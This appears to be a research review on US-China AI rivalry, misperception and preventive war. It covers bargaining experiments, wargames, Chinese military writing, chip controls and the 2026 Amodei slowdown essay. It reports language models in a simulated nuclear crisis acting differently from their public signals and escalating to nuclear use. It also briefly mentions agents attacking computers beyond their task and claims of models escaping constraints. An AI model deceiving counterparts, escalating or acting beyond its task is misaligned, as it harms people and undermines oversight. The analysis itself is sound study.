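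The declining players were right to be afraid, since rising players offered them less than half a token on average when the game reached the second stage. Announcements about future offers had no detectable effect on whether declining players fought, as one would expect of cheap talk.

Letting the rising player make a binding promise reduced early fighting to 44.3%. The main remaining obstacle was greed, or perhaps a sense of fairness. In 42% of cases, the rising player promised less than the 11 tokens that war was worth. Fighting followed about 60% of those low offers and 32% of the adequate ones. Chatting before each round and playing repeatedly with the same partner also made early wars less common. Early wars almost disappeared when war was very expensive and the rising player offered everything available in the first stage.

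Quek reached a compatible result in *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015). The inability to make binding promises sharply increased conflict when power was shifting, whereas hiding information from players made no significant difference. These games are some of the best evidence for the view that those who fear a rival have often read it correctly, because the players understood each other well enough and fought because promises could not be enforced.

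#### Does strength itself create fear?

*The Damocles Delusion* reports that people who feel their own side is powerful perceive more threat than people who feel it is weak. The evidence comes from experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites and American foreign policy documents from the Cold War. In another American experiment, people perceived more threat when their country was rising than when it was declining.

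Earlier experiments on feeling powerful have replicated poorly, which is a reason for caution. But this finding has stronger support than they do, because it also appears among real elites and in documents that officials wrote in private. It would help explain why Americans worry so much about China even though the US is ahead. However, people who feel threatened do not necessarily attack, and the declining players in the bargaining game had a reason to fight regardless of how they felt.

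### People playing out an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the future of AI, usually with four teams playing governments, such as China and the United States, and leading technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) summarises what the game's developers concluded from running it. The companies usually end up racing each other, and they tell governments that they care about safety but often give it a low priority internally. Teams try to gather the scarce inputs of AI research, such as chips, data and skilled people. Cutting a rival's chip supply slows its progress without stopping it, and makes the situation less stable.

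In these games, governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes attack the leader to stop it from deploying "radically transformative AI". The games' developers have become more worried about this over time. Escalation seems to begin with the follower's belief about what the leader will be able to do, whether or not the leader has threatened anyone. This resembles the bargaining game with the roles reversed, since here the weaker side strikes before its position becomes hopeless.

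Of the studies with human players, this one matches the subject most closely but is also the least controlled. Its use of "sometimes" doesn't establish how often the outcome occurs. The conclusions rest on the judgement of the people who designed and ran the game, which is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Players who have just heard that AI may transform the world will naturally treat a rival's lead as an emergency. To learn whether the lead or the briefing causes the attacks, someone would have to run the same game with a less dramatic account of what AI can do.

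In *AI GONE AWRY Game*, Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas gave people from government, the armed forces, industry and academia a simulated crisis over Taiwan and a new AI tool to help manage it. They ran the game between August 2023 and November 2024. It concerns how people use AI under pressure, not how they judge a rival with better AI.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses a mathematical model of the United States and China instead of human players. In the basic version, cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but each side does best by sabotaging the other. Laboratory results are a reason for caution about such predictions, whether of conflict or of peace. Theory predicted no attacks in the rocket game, but up to 70% of pairs had one. In the bargaining game, players avoided war in the first stage more than 40% of the time, although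 theory predicted that war was certain.

Almost all these laboratory games have two sides, while AI competition involves more. In another of Quek's experiments, on the use of nuclear options, players were mostly peaceful in pairs but became much more willing to strike when a third player joined.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used three language models instead of people. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, one with better technology and 1,944 warheads, the other with 347 warheads and a larger army. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

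On every turn, each model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. Their options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000, with 450 marking the first use of nuclear weapons, but the models saw only descriptions, not the scores. The program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was an accident.

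#### How well they predicted each other

The table gives Payne's measures in points on that scale. A positive bias means the model predicted more restraint than its opponents showed, and a negative bias means it predicted more aggression than they showed.

| Model | Average error in games without a deadline | Overall bias | Average miss when it underestimated the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 172 |
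| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 135 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 179 |

A 170-point error is the difference between a major conventional operation and a nuclear demonstration. Claude was the best forecaster and had almost no bias overall, but when it underestimated an opponent, it did so by a wide margin. On average, GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' hostility and Gemini overestimated it, so the models didn't share a tendency to see too much hostility.

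The models sometimes misread each other's intentions. Claude often acted more aggressively than it had signalled, and GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control when it was a deliberate strategy. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Gemini noted that an opponent's empty threats might be hiding a real attack, but still predicted a lesser move just before the attack.

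Deadlines changed how the models behaved. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in open-ended games against the other models and lost all of them, but it won 75% of its games with a deadline. Claude won every open-ended game but only a third of those with a deadline. An opponent that had learned what to expect from GPT-5.2 in one setting would have badly misjudged it in the other. People may also become more aggressive when they have less time to think. Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer found, partly through a time-pressure experiment, that intuition favours retaliation and the deterrence model, while careful thought favours diplomacy.

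#### What set off escalation

At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Nuclear threats and attacks led the opponent to de-escalate only a quarter of the time, and no model ever made a concession, however badly it was losing. But in a scenario about defending an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing, while Claude and Gemini reached the brink of all-out war within 16 turns.

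The rules explain some of this. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a large enough lead won the game. Restraint therefore usually lost unless both sides practised it. The models' briefings also described the opponent as either an erratic leader with a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk or an imperialist power determined to dominate, so a model that expected hostility was partly repeating what Payne had told it. In the scenarios about a rising power, some models argued for acting before the balance shifted, but they had been told in their instructions that the opportunity might not come again.

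Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that the deadlines came with different scenarios, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios. Newer models have since replaced all three in the study.

Even a much larger tournament would only measure how models play a game, and leaders might behave quite differently. Unlike leaders, models don't risk losing cities or elections. They also learned from human writing, including much Cold War strategy, so their reasoning in its terms is unsurprising. Payne cites a study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents. The results are most useful to officials who may rely on such models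 for advice, and as a source of ideas to test on people.

### How to test the provocation claim

Only a few of these studies bear directly on unequal capability. The rocket game with a head start and the bargaining game with a rising player varied relative strength while holding the rest of the game fixed, and *The Damocles Delusion* measured how strong people felt. Intelligence Rising has leaders and followers but no controlled comparison. The button games, the signalling experiments and the surveys in China and the United States show how people react to a threat. They can help predict how a leader and a follower would treat each other only if the capability gap doesn't change those reactions, and the rocket game suggests that it does.

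None of these studies tests the full claim that fear leads a weaker party to hedge and that the hedge makes the stronger party hostile. In the rocket game, the weaker players chose whether to arm, so those who did may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. Many of the leading players also attacked before finding out whether the weaker ones had armed. A better experiment would keep the head start and add four things.

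- **Fear at random.** Some weaker players would read a true account of an earlier session in which most leaders attacked, and others an account of a peaceful one. The stronger players would not know which account their opponent had read.
- **Hedging at random.** In half of the pairs the weaker player could buy rockets. In the other half this would be impossible, and both players would know it.
- **Recorded beliefs.** Before each decision, stronger players would estimate how likely the opponent was to attack and earn a little extra for accuracy.
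- **Some leaders who profit from attacking.** A secret bonus would turn a random minority of leaders into the type that the weaker player fears.

If the provocation claim is right, frightening the weaker players should lead to more attacks only when they can hedge by arming, and the leaders' estimates of danger should rise after the weaker players arm and before the leaders attack. If leaders attack just as often when the weaker player can't arm, arming isn't the cause. The leaders with a bonus would show how often arming protects a weaker player who is right to be afraid, which an experiment with only peaceful players couldn't measure.

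The experiment would need about 93 pairs in each group to detect a rise in attacks from 50% to 70% with reasonable reliability. That is three times as many as Abbink and colleagues had in any version, and testing whether the rise depends on hedging would take more. In later rounds, the experimenters could hide the size of the lead and offer a shield that can't be used to attack. A smaller version with serving officials would then show whether they react to a hedge as students do.

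## How do governments read each other's AI programmes?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI. One of its commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Outsiders can partly check this claim about the Chinese government's intentions, because a government organising a country for such a race would leave traces in its plans, budgets and chip allocations.

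### What China's government seems to want

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* finds few of those traces. The AI+ Initiative, China's fullest statement of its AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It is about spreading AI through existing industries, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That phrase may sound more ambitious in English than in Chinese, where the term is closer to "general-purpose AI".

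Chinese spending also gives little sign of a serious state project to build AGI. Such a project would need to pool the country's computing power, which the government hasn't done. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

Beijing's treatment of Nvidia chips is stronger evidence because it meant giving up computing power. In December 2025 Washington agreed to let China buy Nvidia's H200, which is much better than most chips made in China. According to Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the Chinese government then required its companies to get permission to buy it, and remarks by the US commerce secretary in 2026 suggested that Nvidia had sold none. A government that thought AGI was close and would decide everything would surely have bought all the chips it could. But a government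 that expected a long contest might well refuse them to build up its own suppliers. The refusal is therefore evidence against a sprint to AGI, but much weaker evidence about China's long-term ambitions.

The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, however, have all said that they want to build AGI. Graylin writes that neither government had much idea what DeepSeek was doing before its breakthrough in January 2025. That counts against the idea that Chinese AI follows a master plan, and also against relying on Chinese policy documents to predict it.

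Americans also overrate China's resources, and Qian lists several supposed advantages that are smaller than they seem. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese makes up about 1.1% of web content, so Chinese and American labs train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. Qian also asked people in Washington how large a lead would let the United States slow down safely, and nobody had a clear answer. If no lead is large enough, evidence of Chinese weakness can't reassure anyone.

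### Who promoted the race story?

American fears of losing an AI race took hold in 2017, after China's State Council published a plan that July to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American policy had done much to shape that plan. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* describes how Chinese strategists read two White House reports from 2016 as signs that AI had become an American national strategy. Some analysts found the Chinese plan close to its American counterpart in both goals and details.

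American companies soon found uses for the fear. Transformer's account, which draws on a paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, gives many examples:

- In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and said OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
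- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, facing the Senate over a privacy scandal, warned that restricting American innovation would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.
- Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large defence contracts.
- In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

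The story may still be true. The US Air Force stood to gain from claims of a missile gap and was badly wrong about it, but people with a stake in a claim are sometimes right. The companies also disagree about what the race requires. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, Nvidia wants to sell China more chips, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wants lighter regulation. Each position suits the company's own business, which is a good reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake.

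Transformer isn't neutral either. It discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic and also funded two of the research centres that shaped the Biden administration's chip policy. The article plainly favours one conclusion, though the funding doesn't clearly point towards any one.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, share the worry that talk of a race could start one. They quote the opening of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which says the United States is racing for "global dominance" in AI. There is a little evidence that such language does harm. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai that summer said the line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

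### Why Washington could still be right

An American official who sets aside the idea of an AGI race entirely can still have good reasons to fear Chinese AI. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology in Biden's White House and now runs national security policy at Anthropic, gives the simplest one in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He says that Chinese technology companies stopped resisting the security services when the billionaire Jack Ma disappeared from public view, and that companies that supply those services with cloud computing and cybersecurity will supply them with AI as well. If he is right, a Chinese lab's intentions hardly matter, because the army can use what the lab builds.

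Graylin thinks Washington's strategy is mistaken, but he accepts much of this argument. He says Chinese labs mostly compete with each other for customers, though the state can still direct them when it thinks a critical national interest is at stake.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, add evidence about conduct. In July 2025 China's premier proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. That November Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 companies and government bodies. The AI did 80–90% of the work, and about four of the intrusions succeeded. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that Beijing would treat an AI treaty as a way to slow the United States, where courts would enforce it, while China carried on. A follower also gains more than a leader from slowing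 everyone down. (Claude, oddly enough, wrote most of their section on the state of AI.)

The espionage is solid evidence that China spies with AI, but it is weak evidence of a plan to dominate, because most large powers spy, including the United States. The prediction of cheating has better historical support, because the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. That precedent is a strong argument against a treaty nobody can check, but a weaker one against a treaty both sides can check.

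A state with no interest in AGI can still want a great deal of power, which matters when judging what a stronger China would do. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di contrasts America's almost religious pursuit of superintelligence with China's practical approach, but also wants Beijing to use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. Di is a scholar and does not speak for the government.

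There is therefore good evidence that Chinese AI will serve Chinese military and intelligence aims, but little evidence that Beijing is racing towards AGI. Those aims justify guarding advanced chips and model weights. They are a much weaker reason to drop safety rules at home, which is what the claim of a race is most often used to support.

### What Chinese military writers say about America

Chinese fear of American AI began before the chip controls. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese articles, published between 1988 and 2022, whose titles contain the words for "intelligent" and "military". Officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics wrote most of them. Very few appeared before 2015. The number rose after the Pentagon's "Third Offset" strategy, which many of the writers read as a plan to use AI to stay ahead of China and Russia,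 and AlphaGo's victories, which came soon afterwards.

The articles treat the United States as a rival, a yardstick and a model to copy. They show considerable admiration for American AI and concentrate on catching up. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University wrote that armies that fell behind in earlier technologies could gradually make up the ground, but an army that falls behind in AI may never recover, "because war may not give you time to catch up". Hu's reasoning is much like that of American officials who believe in a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on everyone else.

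A few writers disagreed. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned that rushing into AI with only vague ideas of what it could do would leave the Chinese army confused and less efficient. Such doubts were probably more common than they appear in these articles, because people who write about military AI tend to be enthusiastic about it and many of these writers would have gained from bigger budgets. The articles run only to 2022, so we can learn almost nothing from them about how Chinese officers reacted to the chip controls.

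### Official messages and real beliefs

A spokesperson's statements are poor evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, because they serve a purpose and the spokesperson loses nothing by making them. It helps to ask who was speaking, to whom, and what they stood to lose.

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on 12 September 2026 about the risks of foreign AI. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* reports that he cited the capabilities of models from Anthropic and OpenAI and warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software flaws on a large scale and carry out complex hacking, putting China's critical infrastructure at risk. Although a security minister has good reason to play up foreign threats, Chen described the technology accurately, and American officials say much the same about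 it.

A November 2026 essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The Party uses *Qiushi* to tell officials what they are supposed to think, so the essay is better evidence than a press conference that influential people fear losing control of AI. But the essay doesn't commit the government to anything, and it suits a government that wants a leading role in writing global rules. It would be more convincing if a Chinese regulator held back a Chinese model because it might escape control.

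Unprompted writing by people with no official role can show what Chinese insiders think. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post from that September by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu feared a future in which a few companies control the best AI, and compared Anthropic controlling it to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. The post spread widely, and most comments from Chinese technologists were supportive. Liu also joked about the censors, which makes the post hard to dismiss as propaganda, although censorship affects which posts survive.

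Zhang thinks political analysts in Beijing make a different mistake. They read the same American blogs and papers as Americans, but look to company accounts and opinion polls for the real motive, or for signs of a coordinated plot against China. They underestimate how many Americans believe what they say. At a conference in Seoul, Zhang told a Chinese attendee that Amodei wants democracies to dominate AI because he is committed to democracy. The attendee could hardly believe there was nothing more to it.

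### The Amodei essay and Beijing's reply

On 12 September 2026, the same day as Chen's essay, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside every frontier lab, limits agreed among labs in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

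The same essay said that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and distillation. Qian quotes him as saying that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" to give themselves "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively".

The Chinese replies came quickly. On 13 September, the Global Times editorial *Targeting China's AI* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that was "packed with containment provisions targeting China". The next day, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. His reply was milder than the editorial and added that all parties should work together on AI. Neither reply denied that AI is dangerous, and the editorial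 listed "technological runaway" among the challenges facing all of humanity, so the dispute was over Amodei's motives and his remedy.

The editorial made several separate claims, and some are much better than others.

| Chinese claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei wants to hold back Chinese AI | He asks for chip controls and action on distillation, partly for that purpose | Right |
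| He would widen the gap first and negotiate later | He wants the largest possible lead, but writes that his steps need not happen in order | Partly right |
| Safety is a cover for containment | He had openly supported chip controls since at least 2024, long before he called for a slowdown | Poorly supported |
| He wants to shut China out of AI governance | His third step is coordination with China | Wrong, though he offers China little |
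| The essay serves Washington's policy | President Trump rejected the slowdown the next day but keeps controls on the best chips | Wrong about the slowdown, right about the controls |

The third claim deserves more attention because Amodei's safety worries and his company's interests often favour the same policies. In People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Chinese critics argue that he is protecting Anthropic from competition. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and cheap Chinese models threatened its sales. But commercial interest explains only part of the essay. A chief executive who cared only about Chinese competition could have asked for chip controls alone, whereas Amodei also asked for limits on his own company's progress, which could cost Anthropic money. In June he had already written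 that measures such as chip controls, transparency laws and collecting data on AI's effects on jobs were not enough.

If Zhang is right that Amodei is sincere, Beijing may have misread him as easier to deal with than he is. A businessman seeking protection from competitors might settle for a share of the market, but someone who believes that autocracies must never lead in AI would not. On the other hand, a sincere person is more likely to keep a promise to slow down.

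#### Did Beijing confuse Anthropic with the United States?

*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof" that the United States wanted technological hegemony. But the ministry may never have treated the essay as American policy, since the Associated Press report in The Korea Times describes the ministry as answering American accusations about distillation. Treating the essay as policy would have been an error, because a private citizen wrote it and the president had just rejected its main proposal.

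Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese researcher, gave Stan's readers a better argument for connecting the company with the US government. Liu said that a company becomes "strategic infrastructure", rather than an ordinary company, once it says its technology will settle national security and the future of civilisation. Chinese military researchers had drawn a similar connection between AlphaGo and American power. It is harder to call this a mistake when the company's policy chief used to help run technology policy in the White House.

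Western writers are just as quick to confuse Chinese state media with the Chinese leadership. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping, but it came from a Global Times editorial. The Global Times belongs to the Party's newspaper group and is unlikely to stray far from the official line, but its tone is usually harsher than the government's. Anyone who took the phrase as Xi's own view would have thought China was less open to cooperation than it was.

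#### Could China accept the offer?

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible coordination with China in the essay it discusses, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. It counts three paragraphs on chips in the essay and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation would look like if the United States wanted China's help with safety while restricting China's computing power. In NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University gave China's usual answer that Washington should remove its containment measures, because trust has to come before talks on sensitive technology.

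Chip controls could make China less willing to join a slowdown, even if it fully believed the warnings about the danger, because they widen the gap between China and its rival. In the race model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that is far behind must fear losing control much more than an evenly matched state would before it will join its rival's pause.

Amodei wants the lead for a different reason: it would let democracies slow down without China's agreement. A larger lead can both give the leader more room to pause alone and give the follower less reason to join the pause. Which effect matters more depends partly on how fast China would advance while American labs held back.

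Amodei's argument assumes that Chinese labs would pull ahead if American labs slowed by more than their lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its labs couldn't learn from American ones by distilling their models, copying proven methods and reading about promising ideas. If American labs released new models later, Chinese labs would have less to learn from. If this is roughly right, the United States could slow down somewhat without the tighter controls that Beijing objects to. But the estimate depends on difficult guesses about how much Chinese labs learn from American ones, and a slowdown that went on for years would eventually erase the lead.

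By November, Amodei (2026) was still combining the two positions that Beijing found contradictory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes his third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

### One possible spiral, step by step

The dispute over the essay was a small part of a longer exchange in which each government says it is responding to the other. Four steps in that exchange look like a spiral when listed in order, though each may have had a motive other than fear.

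In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in such foundational technologies. Amodei echoed this phrase four years later. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* treats Sullivan's speech as the start of two years of steady restrictions. Commercial interest doesn't explain the controls well, because they cost American chipmakers sales and Nvidia has called them misguided. Prior policy explains them better, since a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021. But fear also motivated that recommendation, so fear is the best explanation for the controls. It was mostly fear of what China might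 become, since no single Chinese action in 2022 prompted them.

China's drive to make its own chips predates the US export controls of 2022. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and announced its "Made in China 2025" plan a year later. The controls made the drive more urgent and gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from local suppliers they had previously avoided. When Washington later relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, it partly tested whether the shortage alone was driving Beijing. If it had been, Beijing should have gone back to buying, but it held off. Either it wanted its own industry regardless, or it didn't trust an offer that the next administration could withdraw. Earlier policy started the move towards self-reliance, and fear probably sped it up. Chinese AI labs, which are short of chips, had an immediate interest in buying the H200.

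**Distillation accusations, September 2026.** On 8 September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of maliciously copying American models. Anthropic had made the same accusation in February. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports that the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September Anthropic added that Moonshot had passed nearly 300,000 of its users' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own.

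The Chinese labs' behaviour has an obvious commercial explanation, since copying is cheaper than research. The chip controls probably made copying more attractive, because a lab that is short of computing power gains more from using other labs' results. The controls may therefore have helped to cause the behaviour that Washington later complained about. The accusations reflect both commercial interest and fear, as American labs are losing business to cheaper models and officials worry that copying will cancel out the chip controls.

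Beijing called the accusations groundless and said that distillation is common in the industry. ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) reports that Beijing also accused Washington of a double standard. Graylin defends distillation on similar grounds, pointing out that the American company Cursor built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi. The comparison is weak because Moonshot had published Kimi for others to download, while Anthropic says the Chinese labs used fake accounts. The accusations were a milder signal than their language suggested, since Washington had not imposed sanctions on the companies it accused, according to NDTV. Washington had a trade truce to protect, and China can cut off the rare earths that American weapons makers need.

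On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. Prior policy and commercial interest explain the content of the draft better than fear does, though fear of American pressure may have affected its timing. The draft looks like retaliation, and Beijing had promised to respond "resolutely" to further American action, but a list of 23 technologies probably took longer than five weeks to prepare. China has restricted technology exports for years, and in 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to its list while Washington was trying to force the sale of TikTok. The draft exempts technology that is already public and doesn't cover access through websites or apps, which protects China's business of spreading cheap models abroad. According to AsiaOne, the commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay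 freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

Two links in this chain are fairly convincing, namely that the chip controls sped up Chinese self-reliance and that they made distillation more valuable. The link between the accusations and the October draft is much weaker. A true spiral should also have made talks harder, but Trump and Xi met on 24 September, 16 days after the accusations, and Washington took steps to set up a hotline with China for AI incidents. Rivalry in one area can grow for a long time without taking over the whole relationship. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, gave NDTV a plausible reason: leaders have to weigh AI against all their other issues, including rare earths and the war in Iran.

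### States that depend on foreign models

Most governments cannot join this contest. They buy access to American models or download Chinese ones, and have to guess whether the supply will last.

Two events in 2026 gave governments new evidence. On 7 April, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. It gave only selected organisations access to the model, so that they could repair their software first. Dodge and Hochberg call these organisations a "privileged class of defenders". Everyone else had to wait. In June, the US government suspended foreign access.

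The two events support different inferences. The restriction on Mythos showed that a private company could decide which countries' banks and power grids would be protected first. Anthropic had a good safety reason for the restriction, since the same model could have helped attackers, but governments left off the list still had the same flaws in their systems. The June suspension showed that Washington could also cut off access, and might do so to allies. This confirmed a fear that European officials already had at the Munich Security Conference in February.

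Axios' reporting from the month of the suspension suggests that it reflected disagreement within the administration about how to release Anthropic's newest models safely, rather than a plan. But Womack's theory predicts that weaker states will find a plan behind a stronger state's actions, and some may have seen a scheme to keep allies dependent. The suspension also hurt Washington's own strategy, because customers are less likely to build on a technology that its supplier's government might switch off. Transformer quotes David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, as saying that the United States wins when "the world runs on the American technology stack".

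A dependent state, though, has less need than a rival to work out the motive. Suppose the American model gives a country's hospitals 10 more units of benefit a year than the best model they can download, and a sudden cut-off would do 100 units of harm. The American model is then the better choice only if the chance of a cut-off in a given year is below about one in ten, whether the cause would be malice, caution or confusion in Washington. A government could therefore believe everything the Americans said about safety in June and still decide to depend on them less.

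Open-weight models are the obvious alternative, because nobody can withdraw a file that a ministry has copied to its own computers. Graylin writes that Chinese open models are becoming the standard base for national AI projects across the developing world. But he wrote this in the spring, before the suspension, and gives low prices and control over data as the reasons. Any move towards Chinese models after June continued a trend already under way, and showing that the suspension sped it up would require a country-by-country comparison.

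Other governments can use the rivalry to bargain. NDTV reports that Washington rushed to make a counteroffer when Huawei bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government. Smaller states have long played larger ones against each other this way, which works best while both suppliers want the customer. This bargaining gives them less influence over the technology itself. In *AI slow down*, published in an Indian business newspaper, Kumari (2026) worries that if Washington and Beijing set the pace of AI between them, everyone else will live under rules they had little part in making.

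Switching to a Chinese supplier also has risks. Di advises Beijing to win foreign users now to gain influence over their countries later, so a government that reads Di has been warned. China's October draft would cover the overseas deployment of restricted Chinese models, which would give Beijing a legal way to withhold them. A country that left American services in June for a Chinese company's most advanced closed model could face the same problem with its new supplier. A country that downloaded an open model would be safer, but it would still need chips to run the model and somebody to provide the next version.

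## Does knowing who is ahead make an attack more or less likely?

Better information would correct many of the misreadings described so far. An American official with full access to Chinese plans could see whether Beijing was racing towards AGI, and a Chinese official with the same access in Washington could see whether American policy was driven by fear or ambition. But two governments that understand each other perfectly can still go to war if one expects to be much weaker later.

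An attack made for that reason is *preventive*: it aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger in future.

### Attacking with full information

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments fight when both could avoid the losses of a war by agreeing on its likely outcome beforehand. One of his answers was that each side knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does, and has reasons to bluff. Reliable information about who is ahead would help reduce that uncertainty. It wouldn't solve the commitment problem, another of his answers, in which the two sides can't trust each other to keep an agreement. Robert Powell argued in 2006 that a large and rapid shift in power can cause a war even when neither side has any secrets.

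Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 units, 10 of them this year and 90 in later years. Each side would lose 20 units by fighting, whoever wins, and the winner would take everything still in dispute. One state has a 70% chance of winning a war today, but its chance will drop to 30% after its rival's next advance in AI.

If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50. If it waits, the rival can give it all of this year's 10. After that, the rival need only offer what the declining state could get by fighting from a weaker position, which is 0.3 × 90 − 20 = 7. Waiting is worth 10 + 7 = 17, so the declining state attacks.

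The war destroys 40 units and leaves the rival with an expected 10, so both sides would be better off with any peaceful split that gave the declining state between 50 and 90. But such a split would require the rival to hand over at least 40 in later years, when it would need to give only 7. Even if the rival sincerely promises the 40 today, both sides know it will later have no reason to give that much.

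In AI, either the leader or the follower might expect to weaken. The United States could fear being overtaken, while China could fear that the American lead is about to become permanent.

With the same numbers, a false belief can start a war. The declining state does better to attack whenever it expects its later chance of winning to be below two-thirds. If the rival's new AI turned out to have no military value, the chance would stay at 70% and waiting would be worth 53, but a government that wrongly expected the chance to fall to 30% would still attack. A belief in decisive strategic advantage is dangerous in this way because anyone who holds it expects the largest possible shift in power.

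High costs usually prevent such wars. If war cost each side more than 60 in this example, attacking would be worth less than this year's 10, and no shift in power would justify it. A nuclear war would cost far more than that. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection of papers, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to change this. Destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once would be very complicated, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons around or find other ways to deliver them.

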